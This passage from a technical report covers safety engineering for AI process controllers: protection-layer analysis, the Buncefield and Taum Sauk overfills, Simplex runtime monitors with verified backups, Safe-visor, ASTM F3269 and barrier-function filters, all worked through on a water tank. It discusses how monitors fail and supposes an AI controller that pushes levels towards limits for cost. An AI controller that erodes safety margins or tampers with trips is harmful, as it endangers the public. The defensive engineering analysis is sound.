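| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard also limits the reliability a company may claim for its ordinary control system. Unless engineers build that system to IEC 61511, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. If they count it as a protection layer, for example because it sounds an alarm, they must assume that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) confirms that the hourly limit still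 stands in the 2017 British edition.

This limit applies even when the operating record is good. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published by the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group in 2009, explains that staff may make small changes to ordinary control software without the checks that a safety system would get. The same concern applies to an AI controller that its developers retrain every few months. The limit covers everything that controls the level, including any operator, so an AI controller gets no separate allowance.

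Engineers argue about this limit more than about almost any other sentence in the standard, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. In the table, a claimed rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour falls in the SIL 1 band, so a company that makes the claim has to engineer its control loop as a safety function. With an AI controller, that would put AI inside a safety function, which is a matter for certification.

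### Layer of protection analysis

Companies use layer of protection analysis to find out which SIL a trip needs. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, developed the method in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Chambers, who works for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, applies it to a petrol tank that ships fill 50 times a year. Each fill takes 24 hours. The figures are typical of studies that companies have submitted to the regulator.

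The team first decides which consequence to prevent and how often it would tolerate that consequence. Here the consequence is a vapour cloud explosion after an overflow. Because the explosion could harm people outside the site, the target is 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in ten million years.

Next, the team lists every event that could start the accident and estimates its frequency. A broken gauge matters only while the tank is filling, which takes up 13.7% of the year. For a human error, the team multiplies the chance of a mistake by the number of opportunities. If operators open the valves to the wrong tank one time in 200, 50 fillings a year produce an average of 0.25 errors.

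The team then credits the layers that would stop each event. This tank already has a high-level alarm with an operator to respond, a second operator who checks the level independently, and an automatic trip that does not meet the standard. Each fails one time in ten. Finally, the team allows for circumstances outside anyone's control. An explosion needs calm weather (a probability of 0.03) and a late ignition (0.8). For each starting event $i$, these factors multiply, and the team adds up the results:

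$$f = \sum_i f_i \times P_i^{\text{filling}} \times \prod_j \text{PFD}_{ij} \times \prod_k P_{ik}$$

Here $f_i$ is the event's frequency, $P_i^{\text{filling}}$ is the fraction of the year in which it matters (1 for human errors), $\text{PFD}_{ij}$ is the probability that layer $j$ fails on demand, and $P_{ik}$ are the probabilities of the outside circumstances.

| Starting event | Times a year during filling | Layers that count | Explosions a year |
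|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | Check, trip | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ship pumps too much | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inlet valve sticks open | 0.0027 | Check, trip | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 21.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 219 times the target, so the site needs another trip that fails on at most 0.46% of demands, which is SIL 2. If the team had examined each event separately and designed for the worst one, it would have allowed a failure rate of up to 1.7%, which is only SIL 1. Chambers has seen this mistake in many studies.

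An alarm that takes its reading from a gauge doesn't count as protection against that gauge sticking. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the gauge display froze while a tank was filling, and none of the gauge's three alarms could sound, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes. The tank also had an independent high-level switch, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the resulting vapour cloud exploded.

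Such an analysis is only as reliable as its estimates. When the Health and Safety Executive reviewed early studies of overfill protection after Buncefield, it found overoptimistic figures for human error and no allowance for shared causes of failure.

An AI controller adds new starting events to the list. It can also undermine the analysis even when it works as intended, because the estimates depend on how the plant normally runs. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a tank that is usually nearly empty and so rarely comes close to overflowing. That practice may change without anyone revisiting the analysis. Suppose the waterworks' operators used to keep the storage tank at 3 m, and an AI controller learns to fill it to 3.8 m at night, when electricity is cheap. If the inlet then sticks fully open while nobody is drawing water, the tank overflows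 in about 4 minutes instead of 21, and an operator may no longer have time to respond to an alarm.

### Demand rates in the storage tank

Suppose the waterworks can tolerate 0.0005 overflows a year, or one in 2,000 years, and that its conventional controller lets the level reach the trip 0.1 times a year. The trip may then fail on at most

$$\frac{0.0005}{0.1} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

of demands. That is SIL 2, and a trip with one hidden fault a century and yearly tests just meets it.

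If an AI controller saves energy but drives the level up to the trip twice a year, the trip must fail on no more than 0.025% of demands to meet the same target. That limit would correspond to SIL 3, but at this demand rate the probability of failure on demand is no longer the right measure. Multiplying it by the number of demands gives a good estimate of overflows only if a test usually finds a fault before the next demand arrives. With two demands a year and one test, a demand often comes first and the tank overflows. If staff repair the trip after each overflow, the number of overflows cannot exceed the number of times the trip breaks, however many demands there are.

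IEC 61511 therefore normally rates a function that faces more than one demand a year by its hourly rate of dangerous failures, as it does functions that act continuously. The target of 0.0005 a year is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is again SIL 3. The existing trip, with one fault a century, fails 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only SIL 1. To meet the target, it would have to fail 20 times less often, and more frequent tests do not count towards the rating.

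The alternative is to improve the AI controller. It makes 525,600 decisions a year, so to cause no more than 0.1 demands a year, it can bring the level to the trip point at most once in about 5.3 million decisions. The waterworks could also add another layer, since the standard allows a SIL 1 and a SIL 2 function together in place of a SIL 3 function, but this works only if the two functions don't fail together.

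### What independence requires

All of these multiplications assume that a layer fails independently of the other layers and of the event it guards against. In the storage tank, suppose the trip used the AI controller's level gauge instead of its own float switch, and that 0.02 of the 0.1 demands a year arise because this gauge reads low. In those cases the trip is certain to fail, and the expected number of overflows becomes

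$$0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.005 = 0.0204 \ \text{a year}$$

This is about 40 times the target, and a more reliable valve or better logic would hardly improve it.

After Buncefield, the official investigation board called for overfill protection with its own level detection, logic and means of stopping the flow (Process Engineering, *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*). If the trip closes the same inlet valve that the AI controller adjusts, neither can use it to stop the flow when it jams open. IEC 61511 allows a shared valve only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

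Under the standard, reprogramming the ordinary control system should not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the trip. Information may still pass between the two, so an AI controller can read whether the trip has activated, but it should have no means of changing the threshold, bypassing the sensor or resetting the logic. Write access is a bigger concern for a language-model agent that can use engineering software than for a neural network that outputs a single flow rate.

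Human operators can also stop being an independent protection layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns about operators who come to rely on a software aid to tell them when to act. An operator who judges a tank's level from the AI controller's own display is not a separate check on that controller.

Even layers that share no parts can fail from a common cause. The standard's example is material that plugs both a relief valve and the trip's sensor. Suppose two layers each fail on 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.01% of demands. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, they both fail on at least 0.1% of demands, or at least ten times as often.

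### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stored energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir that had no spillway. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, the pumps ran at night with nobody on site, and the owner, AmerenUE, filled the reservoir as high as possible because more water meant more electricity to sell. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir and the dam broke. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports an investigation of the technical causes, done for the federal energy regulator.

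Two separate systems were supposed to stop the pumps, and they measured the water level in different ways. The main system used pressure sensors inside plastic pipes on the reservoir wall. AmerenUE had installed it in 2004 along with a new waterproof liner, and had not anchored the pipes firmly because bolts would have pierced the liner. The pipes shifted, probably because of the currents from the pumps, and pulled the sensors upwards, so they read too low. When the last pump stopped, water was already pouring over the wall, but the display showed a level 1 m below the wall's lowest point.

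The backup system had two probes, and at first the pumps would stop if water touched either one. A month after the system went into service, AmerenUE changed the logic so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds. Employees also raised the probes, according to a police report covered in St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). After the accident, the probes hung 10 cm and 18 cm below the top of the wall beside them. But the dam had settled unevenly, and the wall's lowest point was about 30 cm lower than the part where the probes hung, so water could flow over the lowest point without touching either probe.

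In tests after the accident, the probes and relays worked in every condition the investigators tried, including ice and muddy water. A calculation based on hardware failure rates would therefore have rated the trip as reliable, even though it could not act in time. IEC 61511 distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can predict statistically, from systematic failures such as a wrong setting, which they cannot predict this way. Hendron and colleagues found another systematic failure, a programming error that had prevented the probes from stopping one of the two pumps since September, although it played no part in the accident.

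Employees had seen warning signs. In late September they found the water within 10 cm of the top of the wall, and in October they saw that the pipes had moved. They lowered the automatic shut-off by 0.6 m, but the sensors continued to drift. The superintendent later told police of feeling pressure from management after lowering the level. The reservoir released about 5.4 million m³ of water in 25 minutes. Courthouse News reported that the water washed away a park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but killed nobody.

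The two systems used different sensors, but the same company installed and adjusted both, and it had a financial reason to fill the reservoir to the brim. An AI controller rewarded for stored energy would raise the water level towards the same limit every night.

### Whether a good trip makes the AI's quality irrelevant

Even when an independent trip can stop the plant, the quality of the AI controller matters, because the trip sometimes fails and the controller affects the number of demands on it. Some passive protection works regardless of the controller's quality. If an overflow pipe can carry the tank's full inflow of 0.08 m³/s, no command can make the tank spill over its walls, as long as the pipe stays clear. Some pumped-storage reservoirs likewise have spillways that can carry everything the pumps deliver.

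A stopped plant may also be dangerous. If the storage tank's trip closes the inlet at 3.9 m during peak demand, the town will draw the level down to 2.25 m, the minimum for disinfection, in 55 minutes. Under IEC 61511, a trip normally holds the process in its safe state until somebody resets it, so an employee has less than an hour to find the problem and reopen the inlet. After that, the plant must either deliver under-treated water or cut off the supply, including the water for fighting fires.

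A trip can create the hazard that another trip guards against. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes a vessel that separates gas from liquid. A low-level trip closes the liquid outlet to keep gas from escaping through it. If the trip closes the outlet by mistake, liquid builds up and can enter the gas line, which the high-level trip is meant to prevent.

IEC 61511 recognises that some processes are safe only while something continuously controls them. It treats safety functions that provide such control as rare cases that engineers have to design individually. A town's water supply may be one of these cases, and it needs a backup controller that can keep the plant running.

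Other failures never trigger a trip because no sensor detects them quickly. If the internal walls of the storage tank collapse, the contact time falls, but the level, flow and chlorine readings all look normal. By-products from slightly too much chlorine can also build up unnoticed. An AI controller that switches a pump on and off all day can wear it out without crossing any threshold.

Frequent trips cause sudden stops and restarts, which strain pumps and send pressure surges through pipes. Staff are also tempted to make the trip less sensitive. According to an internal email, the height of the probes at Taum Sauk was chosen so that ordinary waves would not cause nuisance trips. Requiring both probes to be wet also reduces false trips, but it makes the system much more likely to fail when it is needed. If each probe independently fails on 1% of demands, a system that trips when either probe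 is wet fails on 0.01%, while one that needs both to be wet fails on about 2%. IEC 61511 requires designers to state in advance how many false trips they will accept. An AI controller that causes many genuine trips gives staff the same reason to reduce the trip's sensitivity.

Still, many processes can be stopped safely. When a petrol tank is full, the ship can wait. At Taum Sauk, an early stop would have cost AmerenUE some electricity sales and harmed nobody. For such plants the argument is nearly right, because a good trip limits the harm and the AI controller's mistakes mostly cost money, provided they cause no more demands on the trip than the analysis assumed. Staff can check this by counting the demands. If demands arrive at random, at 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in the first year is about 0.5%. A waterworks that counts two in its first year should therefore conclude that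 the AI controller is probably worse than assumed, and that its SIL 2 trip is no longer enough.

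## Switching to a verified backup controller

A trip can keep the storage tank from overflowing by closing its inlet, but the town soon needs that water, so the plant also needs protection that keeps it running. Engineers can add a second, simpler controller that they have verified in advance. The AI controller runs the plant, and a monitor switches to the simpler controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

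### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and say that Lui Sha applied the idea to aircraft in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity". Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it ran.

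The architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the plant and needs no verification. A backup controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module, a kind of runtime monitor, chooses between them at every step. Unlike a safety filter, which adjusts individual commands, the decision module replaces the controller entirely. The guarantee depends only on the backup and the decision module, so developers can retrain the AI controller without repeating the proof.

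*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup can be much less capable than the AI controller. For the tank, it could check the level every 60 s, open the inlet fully when the reading is below 2.8 m, close it when the reading is above 3.4 m, and otherwise leave it unchanged. This backup ignores electricity prices, but anyone can check by hand that it works. A closed inlet stops the level from rising, and a fully open one admits more water than the town can draw.

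### The switching rule

The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits. At each decision, the module takes these steps:

1. Measure the plant, and list every true state that the measurement error allows.
2. Starting from those states, predict every state the plant could reach before the next decision if the AI controller's command goes ahead, for all disturbances the designer allows for.
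3. If all the predicted states lie in $\mathcal{R}$, apply the AI controller's command.
4. If any of them lies outside $\mathcal{R}$, or the calculation does not finish in time, hand control to the backup.

If commands take effect late, the state must include those already on their way to the actuator.

The rule works for any AI controller, provided the plant starts in $\mathcal{R}$. Each time the module accepts a command, its check ensures that the plant stays in $\mathcal{R}$ until the next decision. If the module rejects a command, the plant is therefore still in $\mathcal{R}$, and the backup can take over in time. This assumes that disturbances and measurement errors stay within their bounds, that the model is accurate and that the backup works when the module switches to it.

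### Switching margins in the storage tank

With an instant valve and a perfect gauge, the tank's backup could recover from any level between 2.25 m and 4 m. With real equipment, the module must switch earlier to allow for delays and gauge error. Suppose the module decides every 60 s, the inlet valve takes 120 s to respond to a command, and the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.05 m in either direction. If the module lets the AI controller continue now, the module can next intervene in 60 s, and the backup's command changes the inflow 120 s after that.

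The module must allow for the worst case throughout those 180 s. For the overflow limit, that is a fully open inlet while nobody draws water, which raises the level by 4.8 cm a minute. For the water limit, it is a closed inlet at peak demand, which lowers the level by 3 cm a minute.

| | Overflow limit | Water limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 4.000 m | 2.250 m |
| Change in the 60 s before the next decision | −0.048 m | +0.030 m |
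| Change in the 120 s before the valve responds | −0.096 m | +0.060 m |
| Gauge error | −0.050 m | +0.050 m |
| The AI controller may continue if the reading is | at most 3.806 m | at least 2.390 m |

The AI controller can therefore use 1.416 m of the 1.75 m between the limits, or 81%.

A threshold of 3.806 m prevents an overflow, but the true level can still rise to 4 m, setting off the trip at 3.9 m. If the waterworks wants to keep the AI controller from causing extra demands on the trip, the module has to subtract the same margins from 3.9 m, which gives a threshold of 3.706 m.

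These thresholds also allow for the worst commands the AI controller could have sent. A module that tracks the actual commands can be less strict. If the last two commands and the proposed one are all 0.02 m³/s, the level can rise by only 3.6 cm in the 180 s, and the AI controller may stay in control up to a reading of 3.914 m.

Longer gaps between the module's decisions require larger margins. If it decided only every 20 minutes, the margins would add up to more than 1.75 m, leaving no level at which the AI controller could act. The margins depend on the module's interval rather than the AI controller's, so the module can check every minute even if the AI controller issues a new command only every five.

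The recoverable set also shrinks when the limits tighten. If the chlorine concentration falls to 0.5 mg/L, the tank must hold at least 3.6 m of water at peak demand to treat it fully, and the AI controller may act only between readings of 3.74 m and 3.806 m. If the tank was at 3 m when the concentration fell, the backup would need at least 33 minutes at peak demand to reach 3.6 m, and the town would get under-treated water until then. To prevent this, the module would have to allow for how fast the chlorine concentration can fall and keep the level higher beforehand.

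### Computing the recoverable set

The tank has only one state variable, so its recoverable set is easy to find. For larger plants, engineers often use a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, a measure of distance from the target state that decreases whenever the backup is in control and the plant is not at the target. A plant that starts in the region where $V(x) \le c$ therefore stays there under the backup, which makes the region an invariant set. Engineers choose the largest $c$ for which every state in the region meets the limits.

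If the deviation $x$ from the target follows $\dot{x} = Ax$ under a stable backup, engineers can solve $A^\top P + PA = -I$ for the matrix $P$ and use $V(x) = x^\top P x$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot{V} = x^\top (A^\top P + PA)\,x = -\lVert x \rVert^2$$

which is negative everywhere except at the target. The region $V(x) \le c$ is an ellipsoid.

Ellipsoids are symmetric about the target, so they can exclude usable states when the limits are not, which is often the case. Suppose a backup steers the tank towards 3 m and engineers use $V = (h-3)^2$. The lower limit is 0.75 m away, so the largest region they can use runs from 2.25 m to 3.75 m. The AI controller cannot use the top 25 cm of the tank, even though closing the inlet would keep the level within limits there too. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic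 Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such ellipsoids as usually very conservative.

Reachability analysis can find a larger set, because it calculates all the states that the plant can reach from a given starting region. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined both methods for a delivery robot that follows a path along a pavement. They divided the robot's possible errors in position and heading into cells. For each cell, they calculated a tube that encloses every course the robot could take under the backup controller in the next 3.5 s. If the tube stayed within the limits and entered a Lyapunov ellipsoid, they added the cell to the recoverable set. Otherwise, they split the cell and tried again, down to a fixed minimum size.

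The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup, but the robot never has to repeat it. While the robot drives, the module only looks up whether the predicted state lies in a safe cell. Jäger and colleagues also computed separate sets for different path curvatures, so the module doesn't have to allow for a sharp left turn when the path bends gently to the right.

### Black-box variants

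A module can also calculate reachable states while the plant is running. It then needs to consider only current conditions, but it has to finish before the next decision. The black-box variants that Jäger and colleagues mention check whole sequences of commands this way and don't need a backup verified in advance. A sequence might consist of the AI controller's next command followed by commands that bring the plant to safety. If the sequence passes, the module applies the first command and stores the rest. If the next check fails or runs out of time, the module runs the stored commands.

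A stored sequence of inlet commands can protect the tank only temporarily. Demand can be anything from zero to 0.05 m³/s, so the range of possible levels widens by 3 cm a minute under any fixed sequence. Within an hour, that range is wider than the 1.75 m between the limits, so a controller that responds to the measured level has to take over by then.

### Handing control back

An AI controller that fills the tank to 3.8 m every night brings the water within 6 mm of the switching threshold. If the module returned control to the AI as soon as the reading fell below 3.806 m, small ripples could make it switch back and forth all night. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out valves and can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

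One remedy is a minimum time for which the backup keeps control, called the dwell time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, where a reinforcement learning controller drives a robot and a conventional path-following controller is the backup. If the last switch to the backup happened at time $t_s$ and the dwell time is $T_d$, the learned controller may act only if

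$$x' \in \mathcal{R} \quad\text{and}\quad t \ge t_s + T_d$$

where $x'$ is the state that the module predicts for the next step. In simulation, the combination stayed safe and performed about as well as established methods.

Their 2026 design replaces the waiting time with hysteresis, which means different thresholds for taking control and returning it. The backup returns control once $V(x) \le \alpha c$, with $\alpha$ below 1, so the robot is well inside the ellipsoid. In the tank, the module could take control at 3.806 m and return it at 3.5 m. The gap must be larger than 10 cm because the gauge's error could swing from −5 cm to +5 cm while the water stands still. Hysteresis also has a drawback, because if nobody draws water at night, the level does not fall and the backup stays in control until morning.

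### Late switches on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues required their robot to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the supervised controller's steering commands and measured how far the robot strayed before the backup recovered it. They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to compute the recoverable set. In 4,000 runs with the module predicting one 0.05 s step ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m.

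They then tested longer predictions in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip, and on the real robot:

| Steps predicted ahead | Worst deviation in the realistic simulation | Worst deviation on the robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

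With one step, the module switched far too late, because the proof was for a robot that responds immediately and does not slip. The tank would have the same problem if its designers forgot the valve's delay and set the threshold at 3.902 m. In the worst case, the level would reach the overflow with almost 10 cm still to rise.

Predicting 15 steps ahead solved the problem in these tests, but the researchers found that number by experiment, so the robot's safety no longer follows from the proof for the model. Even with no violations in 70 interventions, the true failure rate could be about 4%. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and actuator delay in the offline analysis, which would replace this tuning with a calculation.

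The design also allows several backups. The robot had two, a slow one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one. The module accepts a command if either backup could recover the robot afterwards, and it can switch between them during a recovery. In the first simulation, the supervised controller could stray 0.44 m on average before the module took over with both backups available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single backups. But a second backup adds more switches, which can come at the wrong moment. On the real robot, all three violations at 10 steps occurred with the pair of backups, and the researchers traced them to switches to the faster backup during a recovery.

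In a final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot through an urban course, with predictions 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the backup intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The module took 0.03 ms on average, and at most 4.1 ms, to make each decision, out of 50 ms available.

A neural network's command can also be dangerous if it arrives late, and neural networks usually run on operating systems that do not guarantee when a result will be ready. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the monitor and the backup in an isolated part of the same chip, with an operating system built for fixed deadlines. If the neural network's command is late, the backup acts instead. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the neural network.

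### Safe-visor and probabilistic guarantees

Some models include disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise. If the AI controller were allowed to act only when safety was certain, it could never act under such noise. The Safe-visor architecture of Zhong and colleagues instead lets the designer choose a limit $\eta$ on the probability of breaking a safety requirement over a fixed period.

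Before the plant starts, the designers simplify its model to a finite number of states and compute a table of the safest command in each one. This table is the backup, which they call the safety advisor. At each step, a supervisor makes two checks on the AI controller's command. It first checks that the simplified model would still follow the full model closely enough if the command went ahead. It then estimates the probability of a violation over the whole period. In simplified notation, the estimate at step $k$ is

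$$\hat{p}_k = 1 - r_k \prod_{z=1}^{k} s_z$$

Here $s_z$ is a lower bound on the probability that the command at an earlier step would keep the plant safe, and $r_k$ is the corresponding bound for the rest of the period if the advisor takes over after the new command. The supervisor accepts the command only if $\hat{p}_k \le \eta$. Risky commands therefore reduce the risk that later commands may add. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and earlier commands account for 0.0006, the new command and everything after it may add only about 0.0004.

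Zhong and colleagues tested the method in 100,000 simulated runs of each of two systems. In the first, a car had to keep the right distance from the car ahead, with $\eta = 0.1$. The unverified controller chose commands at random, and the supervisor accepted 27.27% of them. In the second, a reinforcement learning controller had to keep an electric motor's speed and current within limits for seven minutes, with $\eta = 0.001$. The controller violated these limits in every run when it acted alone. With the supervisor, no run violated them, and the supervisor accepted 84.73% of the controller's commands.

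The researchers built the supervisor from the same models that the simulated plants followed, so these tests do not show how well it works when the model is wrong. The length of the period also matters. A budget of 0.001 for every seven minutes would permit about 75 violations a year if the AI controller used it up each time. The method is also hard to apply to large plants, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table of transition probabilities for the two cars took about 1.6 MB after the researchers reduced three variables to one, and would have taken about 149,000 GB otherwise.

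### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) is an aviation standard for this kind of architecture, which it calls run-time assurance. The 2021 edition replaced the first, from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft, but it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

The standard applies to any function, including machine learning, that was not built to accepted aviation practice. Four components surround that function: an input manager that checks data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components must meet the level of assurance that the AI itself would otherwise need for that aircraft. Developers can then update the AI after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

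Designers must work out where the protection applies. If $D_{R_i}$ is the set of conditions in which recovery function $i$ works and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour, the coverage is

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

and the aircraft may use the system only inside $D$. In the tank, a backup for high levels provides no coverage while the inlet valve is jammed open.

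ASTM also distinguishes the bounds that the system must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. For the tank, these are 4 m and 3.806 m. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which would have exposed the robot's late switches. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they prevent chattering and set an acceptable rate of false alarms. It lets them choose how to compute the threshold.

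ASTM's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls away from the terrain and returns control once the flight path is clear.

### A faulty sensor that both controllers share

A backup does not help if the module and the backup use the same faulty reading as the AI controller. Suppose the tank's only gauge sticks at 2.7 m. That is well inside both thresholds, so the module does not switch. If it switches for another reason, such as a crash of the AI software, the backup gets the same 2.7 m reading, opens the inlet fully and leaves it open. The trip's separate float switch then has to prevent the overflow. If the gauge sticks at 3.5 m instead, the backup keeps the inlet closed while the town empties the tank, and the trip at 1 m acts too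 late to protect the water.

A second gauge for the module and the backup would remove this dependence. ASTM also requires the input manager to check whether data are consistent with known behaviour. For example, with the inlet fully open and no demand, the level should rise by 48 cm in ten minutes, so a reading that does not change must be wrong. The waterworks needs working flow meters as well as a gauge to make this check.

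Software shared by the AI controller and its backup can also cause both to fail. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear control systems, where the main concern about common failures is that identical copies of a program all contain the same fault. The usual defence is to use programs that are designed differently. A backup that reads sensors with the AI controller's software lacks this defence.

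Sharing information with the backup can also be useful, because a backup with little information has to be very cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues study when the safety software of a self-driving car may use results from machine learning. They graph the dependencies between functions and trace how a fault could spread through them. For example, the safety software checks for obstacles that the learned obstacle detector has missed, and it can use the output of a learned lane detector if neither detector depends on the other. This independence applies only to the software, so both detectors may use the same sensor, and a fault in that sensor can cause errors in both.

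## Correcting single commands with safety filters and shields

A backup controller takes over the whole plant from the AI controller, even when a slightly smaller inflow would have kept the tank safe. A safety filter interferes less because it leaves the AI controller in charge and changes only unsafe commands. It checks each command before it reaches the plant and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

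### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $b(x)$ that engineers choose to be positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so that $b$ measures the remaining safety margin. Ames, Xu and colleagues applied this method to cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

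If $b$ could never decrease, the plant would certainly stay inside, but a tank at 3 m could then never fill to 3.5 m. Applying that rule only at the edge is enough in theory, but the command then jumps when the plant gets there, which can cause chattering. Ames and colleagues use a condition between these extremes. With a constant $\alpha > 0$, its simplest form is

$$\dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

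Far from the edge, $b$ may fall quickly. Close to it, $b$ may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The condition makes the safe set invariant, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} b\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot b + \alpha b\right) \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

and the right-hand side never becomes negative if the plant starts inside.

In many plants the command enters the equations linearly, as in $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$. The condition is then linear in $u$ as well, and the filter can find the nearest permitted command with a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

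$$\min_{u \in U}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x)^\top \big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI controller's proposal and $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out.

### A barrier filter for the storage tank

For the tank's overflow limit, $b = 4 - h$. The level rises by $(u-q)/100$ metres per second, so the condition becomes $(u - q)/100 \le \alpha(4-h)$. The worst case for an overflow is that nobody draws water. With $q = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.002$ per second, the filter caps the inflow at

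$$u \le 0.2\,(4 - h)\ \text{m³/s}$$

| Level | Cap on inflow | A proposed 0.08 m³/s becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.10 m³/s | 0.08 m³/s |
| 3.6 m | 0.08 m³/s | 0.08 m³/s |
| 3.8 m | 0.04 m³/s | 0.04 m³/s |
| 3.9 m | 0.02 m³/s | 0.02 m³/s |
| 4.0 m | 0 | 0 |

The cap limits the inflow only above 3.6 m. If the AI controller keeps commanding the full inflow, the level takes about 12 minutes to rise from 3.6 m to 3.9 m, compared with about 6 without the filter. To avoid the trip at 3.9 m, the waterworks can use $b = 3.9 - h$ instead.

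The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but the tank's inflow stays fixed for 60 s at a time. With $\alpha = 0.002$, the level still stays below the limit, because the water can use up at most 12% of the remaining room in one step. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the filter would not start to restrict the inflow until the level reached 3.96 m, and a minute of full inflow from there would take it to 4.008 m, above the 4 m limit. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for systems in which the command sets the velocity. Its bound requires $\alpha$ times the time step to be at most 1 and includes an error term that shrinks with the step.

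The table also assumes a perfect gauge and an ideal valve. If the gauge reads 5 cm low, the filter closes the inlet only when the true level is 4.05 m, after the tank has overflowed. To prevent this, the filter has to add 5 cm to every reading. The cap then becomes $0.2\,(3.95 - h_{\text{read}})$, which permits only 0.01 m³/s at a reading of 3.9 m.

At $\alpha = 0.002$, the valve's 120 s delay would not cause an overflow by itself, because the filter starts reducing the inflow 40 cm below the limit. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it would, because the filter would not start reducing the inflow until 3.92 m, and two full-inflow commands already on their way would then raise the level to 4.016 m. A well-designed filter therefore calculates the level at the time when its command will take effect. At $\alpha = 0.002$, with two full-inflow commands on their way and a gauge error of up to 5 cm, it starts reducing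 the inflow at a reading of 3.454 m.

### Predictive safety filters

A suitable $b$ is easy to find for one tank and hard to find for a large plant with limited actuators. A predictive safety filter needs no such formula. It passes a command only if it can find a safe continuation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve this problem at every step:

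$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{AI}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in S,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S_T$$

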